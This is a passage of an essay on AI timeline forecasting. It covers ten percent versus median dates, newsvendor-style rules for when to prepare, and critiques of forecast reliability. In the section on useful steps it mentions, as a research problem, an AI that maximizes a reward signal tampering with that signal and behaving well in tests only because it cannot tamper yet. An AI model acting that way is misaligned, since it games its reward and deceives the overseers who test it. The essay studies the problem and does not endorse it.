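Medians can also make two people seem to agree when their forecasts are far apart. Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo "is now with me in thinking we probably won't see AGI this decade". Both put the chance below 50%, but Kokotajlo's estimate was only a little below that, while Marcus ruled out AGI for most of the period.

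### How much of the disagreement is real?

Ord thinks that people are often just describing different parts of the same distribution, and he also explains why they pick different parts. AI enthusiasts and people worried about catastrophe both talk about the next few years because so much would follow if AI arrived then. More conservative commentators talk about the most probable years, without weighting them by what is at stake. On Ord's own forecast, both are right. A lognormal curve through his 10% and 50% dates gives a 10% chance of arrival in the first three years and about a 25% chance between 10 and 20 years away. Two people who both held that forecast could argue, one stressing the 10% and the other the 25%, even though they agreed on the probabilities.

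Asking both people for the chance of the same event by the same date would show whether they are in that position. Kokotajlo and Erdil were not, because in November 2026 Kokotajlo gave the same event a more than 50% chance of happening before 2029 and Erdil gave it about 20%. They also expect to see different things in 2027. Patel describes Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and can control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

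A disagreement can also be real when only the medians differ. The invented forecasters A and B from earlier share a ten percent date of 2029, but their medians are 2032 and 2046. A gives 94% to arrival by the end of 2040 and B gives 40%, so they would be willing to bet against each other. They may also have incompatible ideas of how AI progresses. For example, A may expect several small engineering steps while B expects one large breakthrough. Ord's explanation fits best where nobody has given any numbers, which is the case in much of the public argument about AI.

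### Clearer wording

The safest way to state a forecast briefly is to give the probability that AI will reach a specific threshold by a specific year. "About a 20% chance by the end of 2027 that AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" is clumsier than "AI 2027", but it is harder to mistake for a deadline. When a forecaster changes her mind, reporters should compare her new figure with her earlier figure of the same kind.

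Where there is room, several dates are better than one. One commenter suggested giving the dates for 25%, 50% and 75%, because American universities already publish admitted students' test scores this way and families seem to understand them. A longer version adds 5% and 95%. The three-date version suits this subject poorly because it leaves out the early tail. On the lognormal curve through Ord's figures, the 25% date is around the start of 2032, three years after his 10% date. Giving the dates for 10%, 50% and 90% takes no more space. For Ord, they are 2029, 2038 and 2126.

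The person who had asked Ord how to explain timelines to friends thought even three numbers would confuse more than nine in ten of them. He had tried saying that AI "could well" arrive between 2030 and 2040, but people found this too vague to be useful. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and consider it likely by 2040.

This works well in conversation because it mentions the early tail and the middle separately, so a listener is less likely to remember only one date. But "can't rule out" is vague, since it fits a 1% chance as well as a 40% one. Using Ord's own forecast, a speaker could say more precisely, and just as simply, that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving in the next five years and will more likely than not arrive by 2040.

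Officials can use more detail, especially if it matches their own calendar, as Ord's breakdown by presidential term does. Ord also thinks forecasters shouldn't keep quiet until the evidence is strong, as scientists usually do, because policy makers have to act on partial evidence. A reader of the AI Futures Project's correction suggested borrowing intelligence analysts' "words of estimative probability", each of which stands for a fixed range of probabilities. That helps only people who know the scale, so the number should still appear beside the phrase.

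All these suggestions rest on experience and analogy. None of the people who made them cited an experiment on how lay readers understand a range of dates. Families put up with ranges of test scores, but that doesn't show they read them correctly.

Kokotajlo's proposal is the easiest to adopt. In an argument some years ago, someone objected to his calling timelines of more than 20 years "long", because the word implied a consensus that didn't exist. Kokotajlo replied that calling 10 years "short" implied one too, and suggested that everyone drop both words and "just use numbers instead". The other person agreed at once. Kokotajlo had also recalled the median in Ajeya Cotra's report as 2050, so the other person looked it up and found that it was now 2055.

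## Why do safety and policy arguments rest on early dates?

People who argue for preparing early for advanced AI mostly think that being ready too late is much worse than being ready too soon. If they are right, the best date to be ready by is well before the median arrival date. How far before depends on how much worse it is to be late. For example, if each year of being late is nine times as bad as each year of being early, the best target is the date by which there is a 10% chance that advanced AI has arrived.

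### When to be ready

Suppose a government wants safeguards in place when transformative AI arrives. Each year the safeguards run before then causes a loss of E, which includes both the money spent and the useful activity held back. Each year after arrival without safeguards causes a loss of L. The government has to choose a date to have the safeguards ready, knowing only the probabilities of different arrival dates.

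Postponing readiness by a year saves E if AI still hasn't arrived and costs L if it has. Let F be the probability that AI has arrived by the readiness date. On average, postponing saves E × (1 − F) and costs L × F. It pays to postpone as long as the saving is larger, so the expected cost is lowest where the two are equal:

F = E / (E + L)

The best readiness date is therefore the quantile of the timeline distribution at E/(E + L), where E is the cost of each year of being ready too early and L is the cost of each year of being ready too late. If the two costs are equal, this is the median date. If L is nine times E, it is the date by which transformative AI has a 10% chance of having arrived. Delaying readiness by a year from that date has a 90% chance of saving E and a 10% chance of costing 9E, so the expected saving and the expected cost are both 0.9E. A government with those costs that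 aimed for its median date would be aiming much too late, because being ready a year sooner would cost it 0.5E on average and save it 4.5E.

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. In 1888, Francis Edgeworth studied a version in which a bank decides how much cash to hold against withdrawals. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a traffic textbook, describes a similar asymmetry for travelers with a preferred arrival time, for whom arriving a minute late is usually worse than arriving a minute early.

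For the two invented forecasters from earlier, whose medians are 6 years away (A) and 20 years away (B), the rule gives these targets:

| Cost of a late year compared with an early one | Quantile | A should be ready within | B should be ready within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 6 years | 20 years |
| 3 times | 25% | 4.2 years | 7.4 years |
| 9 times | 10% | 3 years | 3 years |
| 99 times | 1% | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |

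A and B have the same target date only when being late is nine times as bad as being early. When it is 99 times as bad, B's target is earlier than A's, even though B's median is 14 years later.

The rule still works for someone who thinks AI may never arrive. The burden of keeping safeguards ready forever is unlimited, but the choice depends only on how much that burden differs between one readiness date and the next, and this difference is finite. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, a forecaster who puts 60% on never, and so has no median date, should still be ready by her ten percent date. She should do nothing only if her probability that AI ever arrives is below E/(E + L).

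A bigger limitation is that the rule assumes losses that grow steadily year by year. The traffic textbook also has a version where they grow with the square of the delay, which suits a traveler who minds one ten-minute delay more than ten one-minute delays. With AI, much of the loss might come all at once, as in an irreversible takeover. Let K be the one-off loss from being unready when AI arrives. Postponing readiness by a year risks K only if AI arrives during that year, so readiness is worthwhile once the yearly chance of arrival, given that AI hasn't arrived yet, exceeds E/K. If K is 50 times E, the threshold is 2% a year. B reaches it after about five months and A about halfway through the second year. This version uses the yearly chance rather than a quantile, but a large K still gives an early date.

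Choosing a single date means choosing which errors matter. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), a paper on forecasting methods for uses such as retail sales, matches each kind of forecast to a kind of loss. The median suits someone who loses the same amount for each year of error in either direction, and the mean suits someone whose losses grow with the square of the error. The mode suits only someone who cares about naming the exact year and not about how far off a wrong guess is. Hardly any planners are in that position, so the most likely year, which gave *AI 2027* its title, is a poor guide to when to be ready.

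People don't always follow the rule, even when they know the odds. In experiments, people playing the newsvendor tend to order too close to average demand. If officials have the same habit, showing them a median date will probably pull their plans toward it.

### Whether to take a precaution

Many decisions are about whether to take a single measure for a fixed period, such as funding a team to test AI systems for dangerous abilities over the next five years. Suppose the measure costs C whether or not transformative AI arrives in that period, and prevents a loss of L if it does. The expected loss from skipping the measure is then p × L, where p is the probability of arrival in the period. The measure is worth taking if p is greater than C/L, its break-even probability.

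*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) derives this rule for weather forecasts. If the chance of rain is 10%, people should protect themselves when protection costs less than a tenth of the damage it would prevent. The paper also shows that the newsvendor rule is the same rule applied repeatedly. Here, the government applies it to each future year, and should have its safeguards running in any year by which the cumulative probability of arrival has passed the break-even. The newsvendor formula divides by E + L because L is the loss from being late after subtracting the E saved, so the full loss from a year without safeguards is E + L.

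A gives a 37% chance of arrival within five years, and B gives 17%. If a precaution for that period has a break-even probability of 10%, both should take it. At 25% only A should, and at 40% neither should. Over two years, B gives the higher chance, 6% compared with A's 2%. A precaution for those two years with a break-even probability of 4% therefore makes sense only for B, even though B has the longer timelines.

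The rule also shows which parts of a dispute over dates matter for a decision. For AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo's latest figure was over 50% and Erdil's was about 20%. If they agree on a precaution's break-even probability, they should both support it when that probability is below 20% and disagree about it when it is between 20% and 50%. This fits their shared view that either figure is high enough to justify a serious plan.

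A revised forecast changes a decision about a precaution only if it moves the probability across the break-even point, above which the precaution is worth taking. Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 after the revision that newspapers reported as a retreat. A precaution for 2027 with a break-even point of 10% was therefore worth taking both before and after the revision.

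Two people can also share a forecast and disagree about what to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organization RAND, gives the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who differ in how they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation. They have different break-even probabilities, meaning the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile, and a better forecast won't settle their argument.

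The L in this rule is only the loss that the precaution would prevent, which may be a small part of the total damage. As RAND's report points out, an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. Suppose that early arrival brings a 10% risk of catastrophe and a new law would cut the risk to 9%. If AI arrives early, the law prevents, in expectation, 1% of the catastrophe's damage. For B, who gives early arrival a 17% chance, the law is worth at most 0.17% of that damage. Arguments that go straight from enormous stakes to a particular law leave out the estimate of how much the law would reduce the risk.

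### The argument for starting now

The usual policy argument has four premises:

1. There is a non-trivial chance that transformative AI will arrive within the time it takes to prepare.
2. Being unprepared would cost much more than preparing too early.
3. Preparation takes years.
4. Some useful steps are available now.

If all four premises are true, governments and others should start now. None of them includes a median date, so people with long timelines can accept the argument without giving up their forecasts.

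Some versions need very little early probability, but they depend more on the other three premises. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, an essay that sets out an "ultra-minimal" case for concern, relies on at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. At 1%, a precaution covering those years is justified only if the loss it prevents is more than 100 times its cost. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that high enough stakes justify starting work as soon as possible, even if smarter-than-human AI is a century or more away.

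### Is early arrival likely enough?

The best-known figure for the first premise comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he estimated the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness." He meant that he was fairly confident a thorough investigation would give 10% or more, and highly confident it would give 1% or more.

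He gave no median in 2016, and thought transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away. The survey result he considered most useful was also an early date, the ten percent date for one group of researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll. It was 2024 by the median answer and 2034 by the mean, both within his 20 years. But he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, and he relied more on long conversations with three technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic.

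In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky used the 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years to decide how much of his senior staff's time to spend on AI risk. He used break-even reasoning without a formula, judging that the stakes were higher than in any area of US policy his organization had worked on, by more than enough to make up for a 90% chance that the work wouldn't matter within 20 years. He would still have funded work on AI risk if the chance had been negligible, but at a lower priority, so 10% wasn't a threshold for funding. He called a 20-year window "urgent" for a philanthropist because philanthropy often works through the gradual growth of organizations and research fields.

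Five years later, Karnofsky (2021), in *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand*, gave "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. The early date was the same as in 2016, when he had looked 20 years ahead. The median he now gave, 2060, was 24 years after that early date.

The same essay answers the best objection to acting on such a figure. A skeptic might suspect that a small, insular group has convinced itself of its own importance, and might prefer to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticized one another's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky sympathized with much of this but disagreed with waiting. He feared that AI could resemble a slower COVID-19 pandemic with higher stakes, in which the best available analysis pointed to trouble before institutions were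 ready to respond. He argued that if greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science didn't exist, it would be a mistake to wait decades for the field to form before cutting them. He also argued that the people who could refute an idea won't bother to try until it is better known.

These replies are good reasons not to treat a lack of consensus as a probability of zero, but a skeptic could accept all of them and still put the probability at 2% rather than 10%. By late 2026 the objection was weaker for near-term decisions, because even Erdil gave about 20% to the next two years. Whether anyone can estimate such probabilities reliably is a separate question.

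In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord worries that ministers will avoid the premise in a different way, by choosing whichever date suits them from a wide range of credible ones. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts consider it credible that it won't. The mayor is clearly wrong, but the comparison supports only the first premise. The mayor knows roughly what an eruption would do and that moving people away would save them, whereas people disagree about what damage AI would do and which measures would help.

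### Is lateness really so much worse?

RAND's report compares being unprepared for an early arrival of transformative AI with preparing early for a late one. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and countries with more coherent strategies could get ahead. If it arrives in 2050 and preparation began in the 2020s, the apparent downside is having invested early in testing, monitoring and technical staff, all of which would be useful anyway. Language models did most of the report's drafting, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

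One argument against planning around early dates is that money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems. Premature rules could also favor large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and obstruct defensive uses of AI. They could deter research too, and nobody will ever be able to count how much. Planners may give these harms too little weight because they are spread out and delayed. Finally, if a small chance of catastrophe justifies spending, it can justify almost any amount.

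People who argue for preparing early mostly have a testing agency in mind, while those who argue against it are mostly thinking of strict regulation. How much worse it is to be late than early differs between the two measures, so even a single forecaster should choose a date for each rather than decide once whether to plan for short timelines. Suppose that being late is 19 times as bad as being early for the agency, but only twice as bad for the regulation. The agency should then be ready by the 5% quantile of the forecast, which for B is under two years away, and the regulation by the 33% quantile, which is between ten and eleven years away.

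The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions. The newsvendor formula leaves out this problem because it assumes that a government that acts early is ready when AI arrives. A government that has adopted a bad rule and can't easily replace it incurs E for years before arrival and then L afterward. Early measures that are easy to revise carry less of this risk, which is a reason to prefer them even if a more rigid measure looks stronger.

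### Should preparation wait for better evidence?

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, A and B both want to be ready by 2029, so any preparation that takes more than three years would finish too late if it started now.

A long lead time also weakens the case for starting, because a project that takes five years can't help if AI arrives in three. RAND's report acknowledges that many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, and concludes that people should begin immediately and put quick measures first. If a five-year project protects against a one-off loss, starting it now instead of next year helps only if AI arrives during the sixth year. A gives that year about 13% and B about 3%, so A has roughly four times as strong a reason not to delay the project, even though their ten percent dates are the same.

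The objection from the value of waiting is harder to answer. A precaution can pass the break-even test and still be worth postponing if new evidence is likely to show whether it is needed. Suppose it costs 10 now or 15 next year, and would prevent a loss of 100. The chance of early arrival is 20%, twice the break-even of 10%, so taking the precaution now is better than never taking it. But suppose that by next year the estimate will have either risen to 65% (a one in four chance) or fallen to 5% (three in four). Someone who waits will pay 15 in the first case and accept an expected loss of 5 in the second, for an average cost of 7.5, which is less than the 10 they would pay today.

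Waiting loses this advantage if delay makes the precaution much more expensive. If it cost 30 next year, the average cost of waiting would be 11.25. Waiting also loses this advantage if AI might arrive during that year. With a 4% chance of arrival and the original price of 15, the average cost would be 11.2.

Whether to wait therefore depends on how quickly useful evidence arrives and how much time is left once it does. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up until events are upon us, when only "knee-jerk responses" will be possible. RAND's report adds that governments may not react to evidence they already have. AI systems have passed professional examinations and quickly mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. The report therefore advises against planning automatic responses to particular thresholds.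 It still recommends that officials set clear triggers for reconsidering their assumptions, such as AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks or AI that automates more than half of AI research.

The forecasts of November 2026 support both sides. METR's study of Anthropic led several forecasters to change their estimates substantially within weeks, so useful evidence can arrive before transformative AI does, and someone who had waited for it would now know more. But the AI Futures Project's members then gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, so someone who had waited for evidence that strong might have little more than a year to act on it.

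### Are there useful steps to take now?

Karnofsky once gave a lot of weight to the objection that early technical work would be irrelevant because advanced AI would use such different methods from current systems. He changed his mind partly because transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, in which case its methods would be more likely to resemble current ones. Early work is therefore most likely to be relevant if there is little time left to do it. He had also found specific problems that researchers could start on. For example, an AI system that learns by maximizing a reward signal might tamper with the signal instead of doing its task, and might behave well in tests because it couldn't tamper yet.

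Technical work can be useful even if laws are not. In 2016 Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or counterproductive, because it could slow systems that posed few risks, or push research underground or abroad. He feared that publicity about AI risk would encourage such rules and turn AI researchers against the subject. He therefore used his 10% estimate to argue for research grants, training and careful policy analysis. To test his views, his organization requested 35 conversations with AI researchers and had held 25 by the time he wrote. It met fewer strong skeptics than he had expected, though a few well-known researchers he thought might be very skeptical had declined to talk.

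Publicity and lobbying also use up political capital. If advocates persuade a government to act and nothing dramatic happens for ten years, officials may not listen the next time. But political capital is worth little if it is still unused when transformative AI arrives. Advocates can use less of it by first asking for things that officials would want anyway, such as staff who understand the technology. The objection is strongest against demands that make sense only if AI arrives soon, because those will look foolish if it doesn't.

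### Which policies depend on the date?

RAND's report uses a similar distinction to sort policies. Some make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, while others depend on a particular timeline, and it wants officials to state that dependence openly:

| Policy | What should set its timing |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The shorter of the plausible timelines |
| Research, talent and computing infrastructure | Steady funding whatever the forecast |
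| Help for displaced workers | Observed effects on jobs and wages, with the means to respond built in advance |
| Strict near-term safety requirements | Justified only if timelines are short |

Testing gets the earliest date because a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even before its release. Testers therefore need access to models before then and the skills to assess them. RAND's report judges that being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be substantially worse than building testing capacity too soon. It gives no figure for the harm from either mistake, so its advice doesn't imply any particular quantile.

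Policy on jobs can rely more on observation, because governments can measure unemployment and wages. But expanding unemployment insurance and retraining programs takes years of legislative and administrative work, so even governments that prefer to wait for evidence have to build that capacity before they see the damage. If AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, retraining might not help much, because there might be few comparable jobs to retrain for.

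The report also treats the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 as having "limited operational consequence" for decision-makers. This is right for an official deciding whether to take the subject seriously at all, but wrong for one about to start a two-year project, who could finish in time if AGI arrives in 2030 but not if it arrives in 2027.

### Have officials reasoned this way?

The clearest precedent is military planning. RAND's report notes that defense planners develop responses to contingencies even when they disagree about how likely those contingencies are. It argues that a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11, 2001 needs comprehensive planning even if officials consider it unlikely, and that agencies should plan for early AI in the same way. A written plan is cheap compared with the losses it might prevent, so it is worth writing even for a very unlikely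 event. Carrying out the plan costs far more, so the event must be more likely to justify it.

US controls on exporting advanced chips to China are a more direct example. Ord writes that the White House considered the risk that the controls would push China to build a stronger chip industry, but was focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives soon, the controls have their effect before China can catch up. By 2035, China would have had 13 years to build up its industry, and the controls might have backfired. Ord doesn't name a source for the White House's reasoning or give the probabilities it used. If his account is right, officials have already made at least one major decision that depends on AI arriving early and could leave the United States worse off if it arrives late.

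International bodies have been more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, describes an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. These are the newsvendor's two costs, but the report doesn't estimate which is larger. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes, on a page updated in June 2026, that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Governments that accept the dilemma still have to decide how high the chance of early arrival must be before they act.

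## Can a ten percent forecast be trusted enough to act on?

A ten percent forecast is reliable enough for a decision that would come out the same at 3% or at 30%, but not for one that depends on the exact figure. Transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, so people can only check forecasts of the steps toward it. Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly those steps would come. Their forecasts have been more accurate about technical progress than about how AI would change the world.

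### The case against using these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments acting on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and that a probability is not an explanation. For example, if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting.

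A forecaster can support a probability by counting similar events. A car insurer does this with past drivers' accidents, and its estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

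A forecaster can also calculate from a trusted theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can estimate the chance of an impact far larger than any they have seen. Forecasters have no such theory for AI. Some assume in their models that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much less well supported than the physics of asteroids.

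Without similar events or a theory, forecasters must rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecaster to believe. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which penalizes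 forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

They also think forecasters probably tend to overestimate these chances. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of her range.

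### How far the objection applies to arrival dates

The scoring problem is much smaller at 10% than at 1%. By Narayanan and Kapoor's formula, the number of forecasts needed under the logarithmic score falls from a hundred million to about ten thousand if the exaggerating forecaster never goes below 10%. In their example, the two forecasters also answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, and the true chances were spread evenly between 0% and 10%, about a hundred would be enough. Other people can detect the error when someone keeps saying 10% about things that happen 2% of the time.

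The pull toward the high end is also less of a problem than it sounds. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should report 10%, because that is the probability she should use when betting.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They wrote that if they agreed with that forecast, they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority. They agreed with the 96% only as a forecast of the question's actual test, which was performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought this was weak evidence about AGI. Their objection to arrival dates is therefore mostly about the threshold, and it is weaker against a demanding threshold such as TED-AI.

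Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they thought would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader argued, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The reader is right that governments still have to choose without an estimate. A government that skips a precaution is acting as if the risk were too low to justify it, whether or not it names a figure. But Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is reasonable where a measure would place large burdens on people who reject the estimate.

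RAND's report advises planning for early AI as for any other contingency. This requires a less precise forecast, but it still requires a probability, because officials who plan for "plausible" scenarios have to judge that early AI is likely enough to plan for and an alien landing isn't.

### Where AI 2027's early tail came from

The *AI 2027* team's model of when a superhuman coder would arrive is a good example of how an assumption can determine the early tail. The model extended the trend in AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 40–45% of its runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, all the later doublings put together take a finite time:

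T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling period, however short the horizon was at the start. If the first doubling takes 5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 33 months and a millionfold increase takes 44, compared with 50 and 100 months at a constant doubling time. An AI that needs a millionfold increase instead of a thousandfold one therefore arrives only 11 months later if the doubling time shrinks, but 50 months later if it stays constant.

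A critic who reran the model found that AI's current ability hardly affected the early dates. In the accelerating runs, he changed the starting time horizon from 15 milliseconds to four hours and got nearly the same forecasts. These runs made up 40–45% of the total, so they largely determined every date from the 5% point to near the median, including the ten percent date. The model also shortened the wait to allow for AI's help with research, and it left out limits on computing power. The critic objected most that the assumption that decided the result appeared only in a table and an appendix, when he thought it should have been at the front.

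Lifland replied that the medians in the critic's first chart ranged from 2027 to 2035, so the starting point did matter. He thought it reasonable for the ten percent dates to be similar if progress might accelerate in this way. He conceded that the model went wrong when the time horizon started very low. If AI had been that weak, he would have given acceleration a much lower chance, so the 40–45% made sense only for AI at about its actual level. He was open to making the assumption more prominent, but still thought acceleration had a substantial chance. He also guessed that a more rigorous model would have taken much longer to build and reached similar conclusions about 2027, but the critic didn't believe this.

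Another comment was that the model gave noticeable probability to a superhuman coder already existing or arriving very soon, which the commenter found hard to believe. He would have trusted the model's early forecasts more if its ten percent date had been later and its median about the same.

The critics were right that the early tail came mainly from a judgment about acceleration rather than the data. That doesn't make the tail wrong, since a model with a constant doubling time also rests on a judgment. But someone who gave acceleration a 5% chance would have got a much later ten percent date from the same data. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* now lists disagreement about acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because it can lead to vastly different predictions.

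The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and it has added a method that uses revenue. These methods also extend trends, but they don't require anyone to decide what time horizon a superhuman coder would have. METR's study of Anthropic provided separate evidence on acceleration in November 2026, but Lifland and colleagues note that METR wouldn't have been surprised by progress at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

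### Ten percent and one in a billion

Some skeptics suspect that "ten percent" is just a round number for "I can't rule it out", and some evidence supports them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical ten percent date depended heavily on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. People with a precise 10% in mind wouldn't have answered so differently.

A forecaster who means only "I can't rule it out" would have no reason to change the figure with the date. Toby Ord roughly doubles his 10% when the period grows from three years to five, which shows that he has a definite probability curve in mind, though not that the curve is right. A cautious official could treat his 10% as anything from 3% to 30%. A precaution with a break-even probability of 2% would be worth taking across that whole range, but one with a break-even probability of 10% would need a better forecast.

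Others compare planning for early AI to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to cause some astronomical harm if you refuse. You think he almost certainly can't do it, but he can always name a harm so large that handing over the wallet seems worth it. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in arguments that count the loss of everyone who might ever live as part of the harm of extinction, because then any chance of extinction, however small, outweighs everything else.

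A 10% chance of a loss justifies any precaution that would prevent it, provided the loss is more than ten times the precaution's cost. People buy fire insurance even though a fire is much less likely than that. At one in a billion, the loss would have to be more than a billion times the cost. Nobody can tell from experience whether a one-in-a-billion estimate should have been one in a trillion, which would make the precaution a thousand times less valuable. There may also be an equally tiny chance that paying Pascal's mugger causes the harm. A forecaster's record, however, can show whether events she calls 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time.

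The comparison to Pascal's mugging is fairer for some policies. The 10% is the chance that transformative AI arrives early, and the chance that a given law would then prevent a catastrophe may be thousands of times smaller. If the law is justified only by counting trillions of future people, its supporters are relying on the mugger's reasoning, even though the chance of early arrival is not tiny.

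### What a passed date shows

Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date and another gives it 1%. If the date passes without it, the first had given that outcome 90% and the second 99%, so the evidence favors the second by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now give the second a 52% chance of being the better guide. If AI had arrived, the evidence would have favored the first by ten to one, and the first's chance of being the better guide would have risen to 91%. If the two also gave 10% and 1% to other, unrelated events, it would take about 24 that didn't happen to offset one that did.

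Two ten percent dates from surveys have passed. Müller and Bostrom's poll gave 2022 for machines that could carry out most human professions, and the 2016 survey of AI researchers gave 2025 for HLMI. Neither arrived by its date. The two results count as roughly one piece of evidence, because both forecasts concern about the same event, and if it hadn't happened by 2025, it hadn't happened by 2022 either. Together they favor a 1% forecast over a 10% one by little more than 1.1 to 1, so they are very weak evidence that researchers raise false alarms. They are strong evidence against confident forecasts of arrival by 2025, favoring the survey's 10% over a 90% forecast by nine to one.

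Forecasters can learn more from signs that should appear before transformative AI arrives. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there were reasonably compelling arguments that AI would progress very fast that year, perhaps completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this didn't happen. The length of tasks AI could complete half the time was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress was perhaps 50% faster than usual, without any very large jumps.

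A missed milestone can be much stronger evidence than a ten percent date that passes without transformative AI. If AI had a 70% chance of completing eight-hour tasks by August under very fast progress, and a 10% chance under ordinary progress, then its failure to do so favors ordinary progress by 0.9 to 0.3, or three to one.

If people acted on a forecast, the date passing without transformative AI is even weaker evidence that the forecast was wrong. RAND's report points out that forecasts can change what they predict, by attracting investment or provoking regulation. If a government slows AI development because transformative AI might arrive in 2028, its absence in 2029 won't show that the original forecast was too early.

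### Have early tails been too thin?

The record of older AI forecasts gives little reason to trust experts or anyone else. An analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, cited in RAND's report, found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

Recent forecasts are easier to score because many included a number and a date. In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone, including himself, had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI researchers did better. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

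The table lists some of the forecasts he scored, along with others checked by Lifland and Kokotajlo and by Epoch AI. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard math problems with checkable answers. The other benchmarks test programming (LiveCodeBench Pro and SWE-bench Verified) and computer security (Cybench).

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
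| FrontierMath | Survey median: 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Cybench | Survey median: 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Survey median: 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
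| Largest AI company's annualized revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

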